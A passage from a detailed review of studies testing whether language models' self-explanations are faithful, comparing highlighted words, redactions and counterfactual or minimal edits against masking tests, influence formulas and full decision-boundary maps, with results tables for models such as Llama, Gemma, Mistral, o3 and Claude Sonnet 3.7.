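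*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by the same team, shows how the comparison works. It tested Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). In one task, the models sorted 200 titles of official food recalls by hazard, such as "biological" or "allergens". Experts had marked the words that gave the reason for each recall, usually one or two, such as "salmonella". In the other task, the models classified short passages from 200 film reviews in which people had marked the telling phrases. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to list the phrases that had most influenced its answer, and to give as many as the annotators had marked.

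They then estimated each word's importance from the model's internal values in three ways. The first measure multiplies the numbers that represent a word by how strongly the output changes when those numbers change slightly. The second applies a similar calculation to attention weights, which control how information passes between words. The third, which the researchers devised, estimates how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

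On the food recalls, the words the models picked correlated with the experts' words and with the first internal measure. On the film reviews, they still correlated with the human annotations to varying degrees, but they didn't correlate with any of the internal measures in any of the three models. Randl and colleagues think even the agreement on food recalls was indirect. An expert would mark "Salmonella", and a classifier needs the word too, so two methods can both select it without having anything else in common.

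The lack of correlation is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything, and the three internal measures gave different results. Such measures also often score punctuation highly, because a model needs it to parse sentences whatever the task. Finally, the internal measures give every word a graded score, while a list of phrases only includes or excludes each word.

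A masking test avoids these problems because it uses only the model's answers. The researchers blanked out each text a fifth at a time, starting with the words an explanation ranked highest, and asked for the label again after each step. They then repeated this starting with the lowest-ranked words. If the explanation is good, the label should change early in the first run and late in the second. On the food recalls, the experts' words and the models' own words were both among the best. On the film reviews, the human annotations did better than the phrases the two larger models chose. The annotators were judging the reviews and had no information about the models. If their phrases predict a model's behaviour at least as well as the model's own do, the model doesn't need self-knowledge to get its result. Randl and colleagues also conclude this, and attribute the faithfulness of the self-explanations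 to imitation of human judgement.

Studies differ on whether these self-explanations are faithful. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) also compares the words models chose with human annotations on three tasks, including detecting forced labour. It reports that self-explanations can be faithful at the level of individual words. This need not conflict with the masking results, since an explanation can be faithful and also be one a person would have given.

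Randl and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactual edits. In the 2024 study, the edits to film reviews changed the answer in 94% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 95% for Gemma 7B and 39% for Gemma 2B. On food recalls, the figures were 29%, 41% and 11%. The models usually found the right word but didn't replace it with anything that would change the class. The Gemma models often just put "salmonella" in bold, while Llama 3 might replace it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The prompt didn't name a target class, and the researchers thought naming one would help.

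*Mind the Gap* confirmed that such edits often fail and proposed generating several at a high temperature, then keeping one that passes the check. It also gives a formula for estimating how many tries a user will need. For example, if each try at a text had a 29% chance of working, independently of the others, seven tries would give a 91% chance of at least one success. In the paper's experiments, getting a working edit this way was on average 16 times faster than using SHAP, a standard method that runs the model on many partial versions of a text. But filtering makes the method more like the older search algorithms, which also tried edits until one worked. An edit that passes the filter is therefore poor evidence that the model could predict its own answer.

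### Why a correct answer can fail

Redundant words can make even a perfectly accurate list fail. To see how, we need a measure of a single word's influence. Doi and colleagues use this one:

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x*₋*w*)

Here *x* is the text, *ŷ* is the model's answer, and *x*₋*w* is the text with the word *w* blanked out. The influence of *w* is the model's probability of *ŷ* given *x* minus its probability of *ŷ* given *x*₋*w*. This is the idea behind occlusion, but it uses the model's actual probabilities, which open models make available, instead of a confidence the model states in words.

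Suppose that a model calls the review "A superb, moving and hilarious film" positive with a probability of 0.99, and that this probability falls to 0.95 with any one of the three words of praise blanked out, 0.73 with any two, and 0.27 with all three. Each of those three words then has an influence of 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04.

If we ask this model for the single most important word and it names "superb", its answer is correct, because no other word has more influence. But the model still classifies the review as positive without "superb", so the explanation fails the test. "Moving" and "hilarious" would fail too, because the model changes its answer only when we remove all three words.

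The three influences add up to 0.12, while blanking out all three words lowers the probability by 0.72. Blanking out one word at a time misses most of their effect because the other two keep the probability high. SHAP deals with this by estimating a word's average effect over every order in which the words could be blanked out. Here, blanking out a word lowers the probability by 0.04 if it is first, 0.22 if it is second and 0.46 if it is last, so its average effect is 0.24. The three averages add up to 0.72. The average is a fairer account of what "superb" contributes, but blanking out that word alone still doesn't change the answer.

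Philosophers have the same problem with causes. If two stones hit a window together, and either would have broken it on its own, then neither stone made a difference to whether it broke, but few people would conclude that the stones had nothing to do with it.

### The ceiling for one word

Doi and colleagues' results on 1,000 tweets show how often redundancy is a problem. They found each tweet's most influential word with the formula, and also asked two sizes of Tulu 2 to pick a single word, either by listing it or by blanking it out. The table shows how often blanking out the word changed the model's answer.

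| Who picked the word | Tulu 2 7B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in a list | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| The model, in a redaction | 12.4% | 9.0% |
| The influence formula | 34.2% | 30.4% |

When there are only two possible labels, no method of choosing a single word can do better than the formula, which picks the word whose removal lowers the probability of the answer the most. If that probability stays above one half without this word, it would also stay above one half without any other single word. So for about two thirds of the tweets, no word the model could have named would have passed.

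The highest possible pass rate was well below 100%, so the models' rates of 12% and 13% were 36% of what was possible for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one. On many tweets, the models named a word that didn't change the answer when another word would have. The formula had a large advantage, though, because it runs the model once for every word before choosing one. Huang and colleagues had noticed the same advantage for occlusion, which ranks words by the quantity that a one-word deletion test measures.

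Allowing more words avoids the ceiling. When Doi and colleagues removed the word limit in a test on a larger set of tweets, the pass rate for lists rose from 12% to 22% for the smaller model and from 14% to 23% for the larger one. The pass rate for redactions fell from 10% to 7% for the smaller model and rose from 11% to 13% for the larger one.

### Blanking out too much

Without a limit on redactions, a model can pass by blanking out the whole text. The eight items in the Hotmail list show a milder form of the problem. But redacting more words doesn't guarantee a pass. When Madsen and colleagues reworded the redaction prompt for the Ned Kelly review to ask about "you" or "a human", Llama 2 70B blanked out seven words instead of three, but it still left "awful" and "worst" in place and failed again.

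One safeguard is to run the test in reverse as well, keeping only the listed words and checking that the answer stays the same. Huang and colleagues included a test of this kind. It catches lists that leave out important words, but not lists that are too long. If the model lists every word, the test keeps the whole text, so the answer stays the same.

Comparing explanations at equal length works better. Doi and colleagues fix the number of words. The masking test on food recalls and film reviews removes the same share of the text for every explanation and breaks ties at random. If a model marks every word as important, all the words tie, and its explanation does no better than a random order.

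Masking every word also passes the test only if the model responds to an empty text in the right way. Randl and colleagues found that, with every word masked, Llama 3 8B responded that the text was missing for 83% of food recalls but only 19% of film reviews. Gemma 2B labelled every fully masked review negative. So whichever words it chose, masking enough of them was bound to change its answer if it had labelled the original review positive, but masking even the whole review would not change a negative answer. A tester who doesn't know how a model labels an empty text can easily mistake the effect of this default for evidence that an explanation is good or bad.

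## Asking the model for an edit that flips its answer

A list of decisive words can be correct and still fail the check, because the words it leaves out may be enough to produce the same answer. That can't explain why a counterfactual edit fails, since the model can change as much of the text as it needs to, and the request usually names the answer that the edit should produce.

Madsen and colleagues tried both naming the desired answer and leaving it open. Llama 2 70B had classed the review of the Ned Kelly film as negative. One prompt asked it to make the sentiment positive and the other to make it "the opposite of what it currently is", both with as few edits as possible. The model answered the first prompt with a largely new review. For the second, it kept the original sentences but reversed almost everything in them. "Awful" became "fantastic" and "worst" became "best", but the story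 also became unimportant to Australians, and Kelly became an Irishman with an Australian accent. The model classed both edited reviews as positive, but a reader of the second can't tell which of the reversals were needed.

An open request, which names no target answer, is easier to satisfy when a question has more than two options, because several answers count as a change. Madsen and colleagues found that naming the target answer mattered only on bAbI-1 and MCTest, their two multiple-choice datasets.

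Validity is the share of these edits that work:

validity = (number of edits *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) = *y′*) / (number of usable edits)

Here *y′* is the answer the edit was meant to produce, and *f*(*x′*) is the answer the same model gives to the edited text in a fresh session. Replies with no usable edit don't count.

Among the 2023 models, Llama 2 and Mistral produced edits that consistently flipped their answers only on film review sentiment, and the two Falcon models did not do well on any of the four datasets.

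### Seven models on six datasets

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues put the same request to seven later models. Six were pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The seventh was a model with 32 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. Besides the income predictions of FolkTexts and the math problems of GSM8K, they used four other datasets:

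- DiscrimEval has 70 invented decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a medical treatment. The researchers made the person a 20-year-old white woman every time.
- A collection of tweets about finance, which the model labels bearish, bullish or neutral.
- SST2 has single sentences from film reviews, either positive or negative.
- MGNLI has pairs of sentences. The second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither.

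They drew 250 texts at random for each label, and 250 math problems. For each math problem, the target was the model's own answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10.

The researchers gave each model both the direct request and the one that asks for its reasons first. They ran everything at temperature 0 and again at 0.5, which makes word choice more random.

They reported three measures: how often the model produced a usable edit, the validity of the usable edits, and how much of the text the valid edits changed. The table gives validity as a percentage, measured in a fresh session at temperature 0. The first number in each cell is for the direct request, and the second is for the request that asked for reasons first.

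| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | Finance tweets | Film reviews (SST2) | Sentence pairs (MGNLI) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 / 30 | 6 / 26 | 65 / 52 | 42 / 24 | 61 / 33 | 4 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 / 47 | 67 / 69 | 88 / 93 | 94 / 83 | 87 / 91 | 13 / 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 / 84 | 68 / 58 | 82 / 86 | 84 / 95 | 58 / 86 | 6 / 2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 / 60 | 53 / 37 | 82 / 72 | 98 / 83 | 84 / 72 | 0 / 74 |
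| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 80 | 98 / 73 | 91 / 67 | 2 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 / 46 | 100 / 46 | 75 / 85 | 99 / 86 | 23 / 72 | 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 84 / 70 | 34 / 29 | 77 / 64 | 92 / 76 | 72 / 56 | 3 / 4 |

Validity depended most on the task. With the direct request, average validity across the seven models was 87% on film reviews, 47% on FolkTexts and 5% on GSM8K. On FolkTexts, individual models that produced edits regularly ranged from 6% to 100%. Llama 3.1 8B's 6% may not be entirely due to poor edits. A model that predicts the same income for nearly everyone would score close to zero even with sensible edits, because almost no edit would change its answer.

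With the direct request, Gemma 2 9B gave a usable edit for only 16% of the DiscrimEval decisions, 19% of the math problems and 0.2% of the FolkTexts descriptions (one in 500). Its unusable replies included a lone full stop or exclamation mark, and texts far shorter than the original. The other models nearly always produced a usable edit, except Llama 3.1 8B, which did so 67% to 99% of the time, and Mistral 7B on film reviews.

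Validity is calculated only from usable replies, so it can rise while the model becomes less helpful. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B for its reasons first, its validity on film reviews rose from 84% to 95%, but the share of usable edits fell from 85% to 70%. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 71% of direct requests led to a working edit, compared with about 67% of requests that asked for reasons first, so the direct request worked slightly more often despite its lower validity.

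The third measure, edit distance, is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the longer text. On film reviews, the valid edits produced with the direct request changed much of the text, with distances between 42% and 80% depending on the model. This is partly because the texts are single sentences. In "The movie was boring but visually ok", changing only "boring" to "great" gives a distance of 14%. On GSM8K, the few valid edits by Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B had a distance of about 5%, which is what we would expect if the models mostly changed a number or two.

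Models with similar validity could differ in how much text they rewrote. On DiscrimEval, 84% of edits were valid for both Mistral Small and the distilled DeepSeek model, but the average distance was 14% for Mistral Small and 30% for the DeepSeek model. With the direct request, the higher temperature led to larger valid edits on every dataset except the finance tweets.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also looked for a way to spot invalid edits without running the model again. They found that valid and invalid edits often differed in length. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average lengths differed by 52% on DiscrimEval but only 1% on GSM8K. Such a difference could help someone sort a large batch of edits, but someone checking a single edit would learn more by running the model on it.

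### Asking for the reasons first

In these tests, asking a model what its answer depended on before it wrote an edit lowered validity in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in 11. On DiscrimEval, it lowered validity for all seven models.

One reason may be that the model was told to change only the parts it had named. If it named the wrong parts, or too few, it wasn't allowed to make up for this by changing others, whereas the direct request let it rewrite anything. The lower validity could therefore mean that the models often named parts that weren't decisive, and that the freer edits succeeded by changing more. However, asking for reasons didn't always lead to smaller edits. On the sentence pairs, Llama 3.3 70B's valid edits had an average distance of 38% with the direct request and 77% when it was asked for reasons, so it can't have followed the restriction very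 closely.

The largest improvement in the table, Mistral Small's jump from 0% to 74% on GSM8K, is probably a mistake. With the same request, every other model scored 10% or less in a fresh session and much higher when it could see the earlier conversation. Mistral Small shows the reverse, with 74% in a fresh session and 1% with the earlier conversation. At the higher temperature, its figures were 1% and 67%, in line with the other models. The simplest explanation is that two numbers in the temperature 0 table were swapped. If so, Mistral Small could not do the task with either request, and the jump is not evidence that a better prompt can help a model that fails. Gemma 2 27B is a safer example, since its validity on the sentence pairs rose from 23% to 72%.

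Kalyvas and colleagues found a more even split when they tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured how often an edit changed the model's answer. Asking for reasons first raised this rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in nine, compared with asking for the edit directly. The rate fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. For the largest, with 72 billion parameters, it fell from 94% to 83% on film reviews. Edits made after a request for reasons also tended to stay closer to the original text and to change words that human annotators had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that such edits can look like better explanations while being less faithful, because the prompt pushes the model towards words that look like evidence.

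### Whether smaller models do better

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues state that the smaller Gemma, Llama and Mistral models tend to write valid edits more often than the larger ones, but their tables show the opposite. With the direct request, the larger model of a pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and the smaller one in five, with one tie. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B on all six datasets. On DiscrimEval, for example, 90% of the larger model's edits were valid, compared with 33% of the smaller model's.

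Some of the smaller models' wins are also tiny. Mistral 7B beat Mistral Small on DiscrimEval by 86% to 84%, a difference of one decision in a dataset of 70.

The sentence may have "smaller" and "larger" swapped. It describes the pattern as "somewhat expected" and lists the larger Gemma's performance on the sentence pairs as an exception. In the table, however, the smaller Gemma is far ahead on those pairs, with 91% against 23%. Swapping the two sizes throughout the sentence makes both the pattern and the exception match the table.

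When the models had to give reasons first, the larger one did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, or 12 if Mistral Small's GSM8K figures are reversed. All the exceptions were in the Mistral family, where the smaller model did better on most datasets.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared more sizes within each family and found a much clearer trend. On film reviews with the direct request, the share of edits that changed the answer rose steadily across the six Qwen models, from 17% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 94% for the largest. Among the Llama models, the share rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Across all their tests, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Gains of that size can't continue for long because the best models are already above 90%.

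### The jelly bean problem

The very low validity on GSM8K is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because the model can go wrong on a math problem in several ways, and only one of them depends on how well it knows itself.

If the box of sweets starts at *a* pounds instead of 2, its weight becomes 3*a*, then 3*a* + 2, and finally

2(3*a* + 2) = 6*a* + 4

To reach the requested 25 by changing only the starting weight *a*, the model had to solve 6*a* + 4 = 25, which gives *a* = 3.5. It wrote 3, which gives 22, so its edit was wrong.

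The random target made the task harder than necessary. Because the last step doubles the weight, starting with a whole number of pounds can't produce an odd total. The model had to use a half pound at the start or change another step, for instance by replacing the doubling with 17 pounds of gummy worms.

Answering 26 instead of 22 was a separate failure. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues made this error more likely by asking for only the final number. The model would probably have solved more of the revised problems if it could have written out the steps.

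The table compares what happened with three things that could have happened.

| Starting weight in the edit | Answer requested | Correct answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pounds (the actual case) | 25 | 22 | 26 | Fails, with a bad edit and bad arithmetic |
| 3 pounds | 25 | 22 | 22 | Fails because of the edit |
| 3.5 pounds | 25 | 25 | 27 | Fails because of the arithmetic |
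| 3 pounds | 26 | 22 | 26 | Passes despite both errors |

The target in the last row was a random number from 17 to 26. A different number could have made the same edit and the same wrong answer count as a valid counterfactual.

The remaining possible cause is that the model misjudges its own behaviour. Taken literally, the prompt asks for a problem to which "your final answer" will be 25, whatever the correct answer is. A model that could predict its answer of 26 to the version with 3 pounds would have rejected that version. It could even have passed with a problem that it would wrongly answer with 25. Most people, though, would try to write a problem whose correct answer is 25. If the model did the same, it never tried to predict its own answer, and the failure is weak evidence about whether it could have.

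The first two kinds of error are enough to produce very low validity. Suppose a model builds the edit correctly 40% of the time and, independently, solves 30% of the resulting problems. Its validity will be about 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, apart from the occasional edit that passes by luck. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest validity of the seven models with the direct request, at 13%.

A tester could separate these causes by solving each edited problem independently to check that the edit was well built, then comparing the correct answer with the model's to see whether the model could solve it. To test self-knowledge, the tester could show the model the edited problem in a fresh session and ask what it would answer if it had to reply immediately, without working through the problem. If it forecast 26 and then answered 26, it would have predicted its own mistake. None of the study's three measures makes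 these distinctions, so we can't tell from the GSM8K results how often the models misjudged themselves.

FolkTexts is better suited to this test. It requires no arithmetic, and the edited person doesn't exist, so there is no correct income to predict. If the model changes someone's occupation to get a prediction above $50,000 and still predicts less, it was wrong about what would change its answer. It may also have followed the instructions badly, as some of the smaller models often did. The distilled DeepSeek model produced a usable edit for every description, but only 34% of those edits changed its prediction.

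### Easy passes on film reviews

High validity is just as hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B, both Gemma models and Mistral Small scored at least 94% on film reviews with the direct request. But almost any sentiment classifier, even one built from a list of happy and sad words, will change its answer if "awful" becomes "wonderful", so a high score doesn't require self-knowledge.

The prompts don't require self-knowledge either. Both Madsen and colleagues and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ask for a text with a different sentiment, which is an ordinary writing task. Mentioning the model in the prompt didn't visibly change the kind of edit Madsen and colleagues got, and any reader would accept both of the following versions as positive. Llama 2 70B called the film "powerful and moving" when it was asked to make the Ned Kelly review positive in the eyes of "a human". When it was asked to make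 the review positive in its own eyes, it praised the cinematography and called the film a "must-see".

Sentence pairs allow a similar shortcut. Suppose the model answers that "A man sits on a bench" doesn't imply "The man is asleep". It can flip its answer by adding to the first sentence that the man is asleep. Nearly every model that can do the task would then answer that the second sentence follows.

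A tester could measure how much of a model's validity comes from such edits by giving each edit to several other models as well as to the one that wrote it. If the others changed their answers just as often, the edits would contain nothing specific to the model that wrote them. An edit that changed only that model's answer would be more interesting, especially if the model could produce edits like that reliably.

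Low validity on an easy task is more informative, though mainly about basic competence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% on film reviews in tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. The same model scored 80% on different film reviews in tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, and 97% when it could see its original answer while writing the edit. Its score depended on the texts and the prompt, so a single figure for a model's validity means little without them.

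### Which models the evidence covers

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all available by early 2025. They suggested extending the work to the full DeepSeek-R1 and to closed models such as OpenAI's o3. The version they published that November has the same overall conclusion, that models sometimes have trouble writing these edits and often don't give the intended answer when run on them.

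The study by Kalyvas and colleagues dates from September 2026, but it tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models released in 2024. No one appears to have published a replication on models released in 2026. Current models would probably do far better on GSM8K because they make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but they have little room to improve on film reviews. Improvement on either task would not necessarily reflect better self-knowledge.

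The strongest models with published results are GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Mayne and colleagues included in their 2025 study. They found that edits often failed to change the answer. They also found a trade-off between validity (whether an edit changes the answer) and minimality (how close it is to the smallest edit that would).

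## Asking for the smallest edit that flips the answer

An edit can flip a model's answer and still show little about how the model decides. In the clinician's example, the model replied that it would have rated the man as low risk at a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135. If so, its answer changes somewhere between 110 and 135. A reply of 80 would probably also pass the check, but it would only show that the answer changes somewhere between 80 and 135. And if the edit also changed the man's age and cholesterol, we couldn't tell whether his blood pressure mattered.

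The smallest edit that flips the answer is more informative than a larger one because it lies at the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. Mayne and colleagues call such an edit minimal. A minimal edit is also more useful to someone who wants a different result, since lowering blood pressure by 25 points is easier than lowering it by 55.

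Even a minimal edit can mislead if the model's decision boundary is irregular. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank's model whose decision about a customer changes if the customer works more hours, but changes back if the customer works even more. Someone who saw only the smaller change would wrongly assume that more hours always help.

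The text studies measured how much of the text an edit changed, but not whether it changed more than necessary. To check that, a tester has to know the smallest edit that would have flipped the answer, and there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

### Mapping every answer

Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables instead of free text. Each case has two to four features, each with a fixed list of possible values, and a template turns the case into a prompt.

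| Dataset | Question | Features | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | 1,920 |
| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Area (500 to 10,000 sq ft, in steps of 500), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol | 1,936 |

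The tables contain every combination of values, including a 17-year-old with a doctorate and a five-bedroom house of 500 square feet. The researchers ran each model on every case and recorded its answers, which gave them a complete map of its decision boundary. The test compares a model's edits only with its own answers, so the model doesn't have to be right about incomes or house prices.

The researchers could also use the map to look up the model's answer to an edited case instead of asking again in a fresh session, because each answer there comes from a prompt that contained only the case and the question.

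After each answer, they asked the model to revise the case so that it would give the other answer. In one version of the request, they set no limit on the size of the revision. In the other, they asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, explained how they would measure size, and told the model to land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". Both versions listed the values each feature could take.

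### Measuring the overshoot

To measure size, they used a formula that John Gower published in 1971. For cases with *p* features, the Gower's distance between the original case *z* and the edited case *z′* is

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) · Σₖ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

The formula divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averages the results. For education, the change is the number of levels moved, and for sex it is 0 or 1. The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature.

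The excess distance is how much further the edit went than necessary:

excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*)

Here *z*\* is the closest case to the original that gets the other answer. Mayne and colleagues averaged the excess distance over valid edits only. They also reported exact matches, the share of all cases in which the model's edit worked and no smaller edit would have.

Suppose a model prices an invented house below $1.5 million. The house has 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 2,000 square feet, and enlarging it to 4,000 square feet is just enough to flip the answer. The area changes by 2,000 square feet out of a range of 9,500 and the other three features stay the same, so the distance is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.053. No edit to the other features could be smaller, because adding just one bedroom gives a distance of 0.063.

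The table shows how some possible edits would score.

| Edited house | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 sq ft | 0.013 | Invalid |
| 3,500 sq ft | 0.039 | Invalid |
| 4,000 sq ft | 0.053 | Valid, exact match |
| 4,500 sq ft | 0.066 | Valid, excess of 0.013 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.669 | Valid, excess of 0.616 |

The last house is the largest in the dataset. The edit changes its area by 84% of the range, its bedrooms by 50%, and its bathrooms and floors by 67% each, for an average of 0.669. As an explanation, it shows only that the model predicts high prices for very large houses.

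### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

OpenAI's o3 often gave that kind of explanation. When asked to raise a house's price above $1.5 million with no limit on the size of the edit, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. On heart disease, 34% of its edits set every feature to its maximum or minimum. The models didn't go to extremes on income, perhaps because neither age nor education always raises it, but they did tend to repeat certain answers. To get an income above $50,000, Llama 3.3 70B often chose someone aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree.

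The next table gives validity for all seven models, with the average excess distance of the valid edits in brackets. The figures before each arrow are for the request with no size limit, and those after it are for the request for the smallest change.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% (0.15) → 50% (0.02) | 100% (0.32) → 15% (0.01) | 100% (0.19) → 32% (0.01) |
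| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% (0.14) → 15% (0.03) | 100% (0.41) → 10% (0.01) | 100% (0.30) → 25% (0.01) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 89% (0.11) → 11% (0.01) | 92% (0.35) → 13% (0.01) | 94% (0.41) → 34% (0.02) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 93% (0.06) → 10% (0.01) | 78% (0.30) → 21% (0.03) | 91% (0.30) → 25% (0.01) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% (0.11) → 67% (0.02) | 100% (0.37) → 18% (0.07) | 100% (0.47) → 23% (0.07) |
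| GPT-4.1 | 99% (0.15) → 52% (0.03) | 100% (0.38) → 19% (0.05) | 100% (0.34) → 19% (0.01) |
| o3 | 100% (0.16) → 50% (0.02) | 100% (0.42) → 40% (0.01) | 100% (0.50) → 32% (0.02) |

With no size limit, nearly all edits were valid, but most went far past the decision boundary. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly made edits too small to reach the boundary. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on income, from 96% to 20% on house prices and from 98% to 27% on heart disease.

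The valid edits in the second condition were much closer to the boundary on average, but this is partly because the average includes only valid edits. An edit's excess can't be larger than the edit itself. If a model always makes tiny edits, the only valid ones are for cases already near the boundary, and their excess is small whether or not the model can predict where the boundary is.

Exact matches have a similar weakness. The smallest possible edit to a house changes its area by 500 square feet. A model that always made this edit in the right direction would score an exact match on every house one step from the boundary. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model may have done something like this on house prices. Only 13% of its edits were valid, but about nine in ten of those were exact matches. Mayne and colleagues don't compare the models with such a fixed rule, so even the low rates of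 exact matches may overstate how well the models could predict their own boundaries.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Mayne and colleagues also found the trade-off between validity and minimality when they replaced Gower's distance with three other measures in tests of Llama 3.3 70B. Wachter and colleagues had shown that the choice of distance can change which counterfactual counts as closest. Two of the new measures scaled the differences by the spread of each feature, and the third compared the meaning of the two descriptions. Under every measure, validity was 100% without a size limit and between 12% and 15% when the model was asked for the smallest change. Mayne and colleagues say that this test used house prices, but their figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's income results in the main experiment, so it probably used income.

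They also had o3 write 20 versions of each request and tested them all with Llama on house prices. The results varied only slightly, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Running the experiment at temperature 1 instead of 0 gave the same overall pattern, although a few figures moved by 13 or 14 percentage points.

Another possible cause of the failures is an unstable boundary. A model can hardly find a boundary that moves whenever someone rewords the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues later criticised tests of self-explanations for ignoring this kind of variation. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 50 versions of the income question at a temperature of 1. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. This is good evidence that an unstable boundary was not the main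 cause, at least for this model and dataset.

Finally, the models may have been bad at calculating distances. To test this, the researchers showed each model a house and four randomly chosen alternatives 1,000 times, and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table compares the results with the share of exact matches when they asked for the smallest change.

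| Model | Distance test | Exact match, income | Exact match, house prices | Exact match, heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 9% | 7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 99% | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 100% | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 71% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 31% | 11% | 10% |
| o3 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 18% |

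Gemma was the worst at comparing distances but had the highest share of exact matches on income. The two DeepSeek models made almost no mistakes on the distance test, yet had the lowest shares of exact matches on income. Poor arithmetic may have held back some of the weaker models, but it can't explain the failures of the three that did best on the distance test.

More capable models weren't consistently better at finding the smallest edit either. Averaged over the three datasets, o3 had the most exact matches, but Gemma 2, one of the weakest models in the study, came second. The three models that reason at length before answering didn't generally do better than the other four.

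### What the models reasoned about

A model could find the smallest edit that flips its answer by already knowing where its decision boundary is, or by thinking of several edits and predicting its answer to each. The second method is a form of self-prediction, and we would expect signs of it in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model on house prices.

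They found no explicit attempts at self-prediction. The model compared the distances of several revisions, but it often wrote as if some other system that it couldn't examine would set the price. It never addressed whether a revision would change its own answer, although the request referred to "your answer".

In one published trace, from the version with no size limit, the model has priced a house with 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors above $1.5 million. The model reasons that larger homes tend to be more expensive and that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. It chooses 2,000 square feet, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors because these describe a more modest house. This reasoning requires only general knowledge of house prices and doesn't address how this particular model sets them.

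A trace doesn't record everything a model computes, so the model might have used information about itself without writing it down. If it did, that information wasn't good enough to produce valid minimal edits. The four models that don't write out their reasoning had even less chance to work through alternatives, because the prompt told them to return only the revised data.

The researchers then told the DeepSeek model to predict itself, by following six steps:

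1. Propose a revision.
2. Imagine seeing the revised house in a new session, and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer is the one requested.
4. Move closer to the original house if it is, and further away if it isn't.
5. Repeat for at least five different revisions.
6. Return the closest revision that works.

With this procedure, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, or about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The procedure should lead to the boundary if the predictions in step 2 are accurate. Mayne and colleagues noticed that the predictions were often wrong, but they did not measure how often.

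They write that the model followed the steps well, but the trace they published suggests that it didn't always. The trace starts from a house of 10,000 square feet with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors. The model works out the distance for four possible changes and picks the smallest, a reduction to 9,500 square feet. It reasons that 500 square feet "might be enough" because area is an important factor. It then writes that it will simulate the prediction, and concludes that the revised house would probably be priced below $1.5 million. That is its only prediction, and it rests on the same general knowledge about houses as before. So the experiment shows that this prompt didn't help much, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the model actually tested five revisions against forecasts of its own answers.

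Mayne and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in training. Models learn to predict text about the outside world and to solve problems, but the usual training methods never reward them for predicting their own answers in a separate session. The researchers think learning to do this will probably require new training objectives, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) has since trained models to make that kind of prediction.

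### How much the failures show

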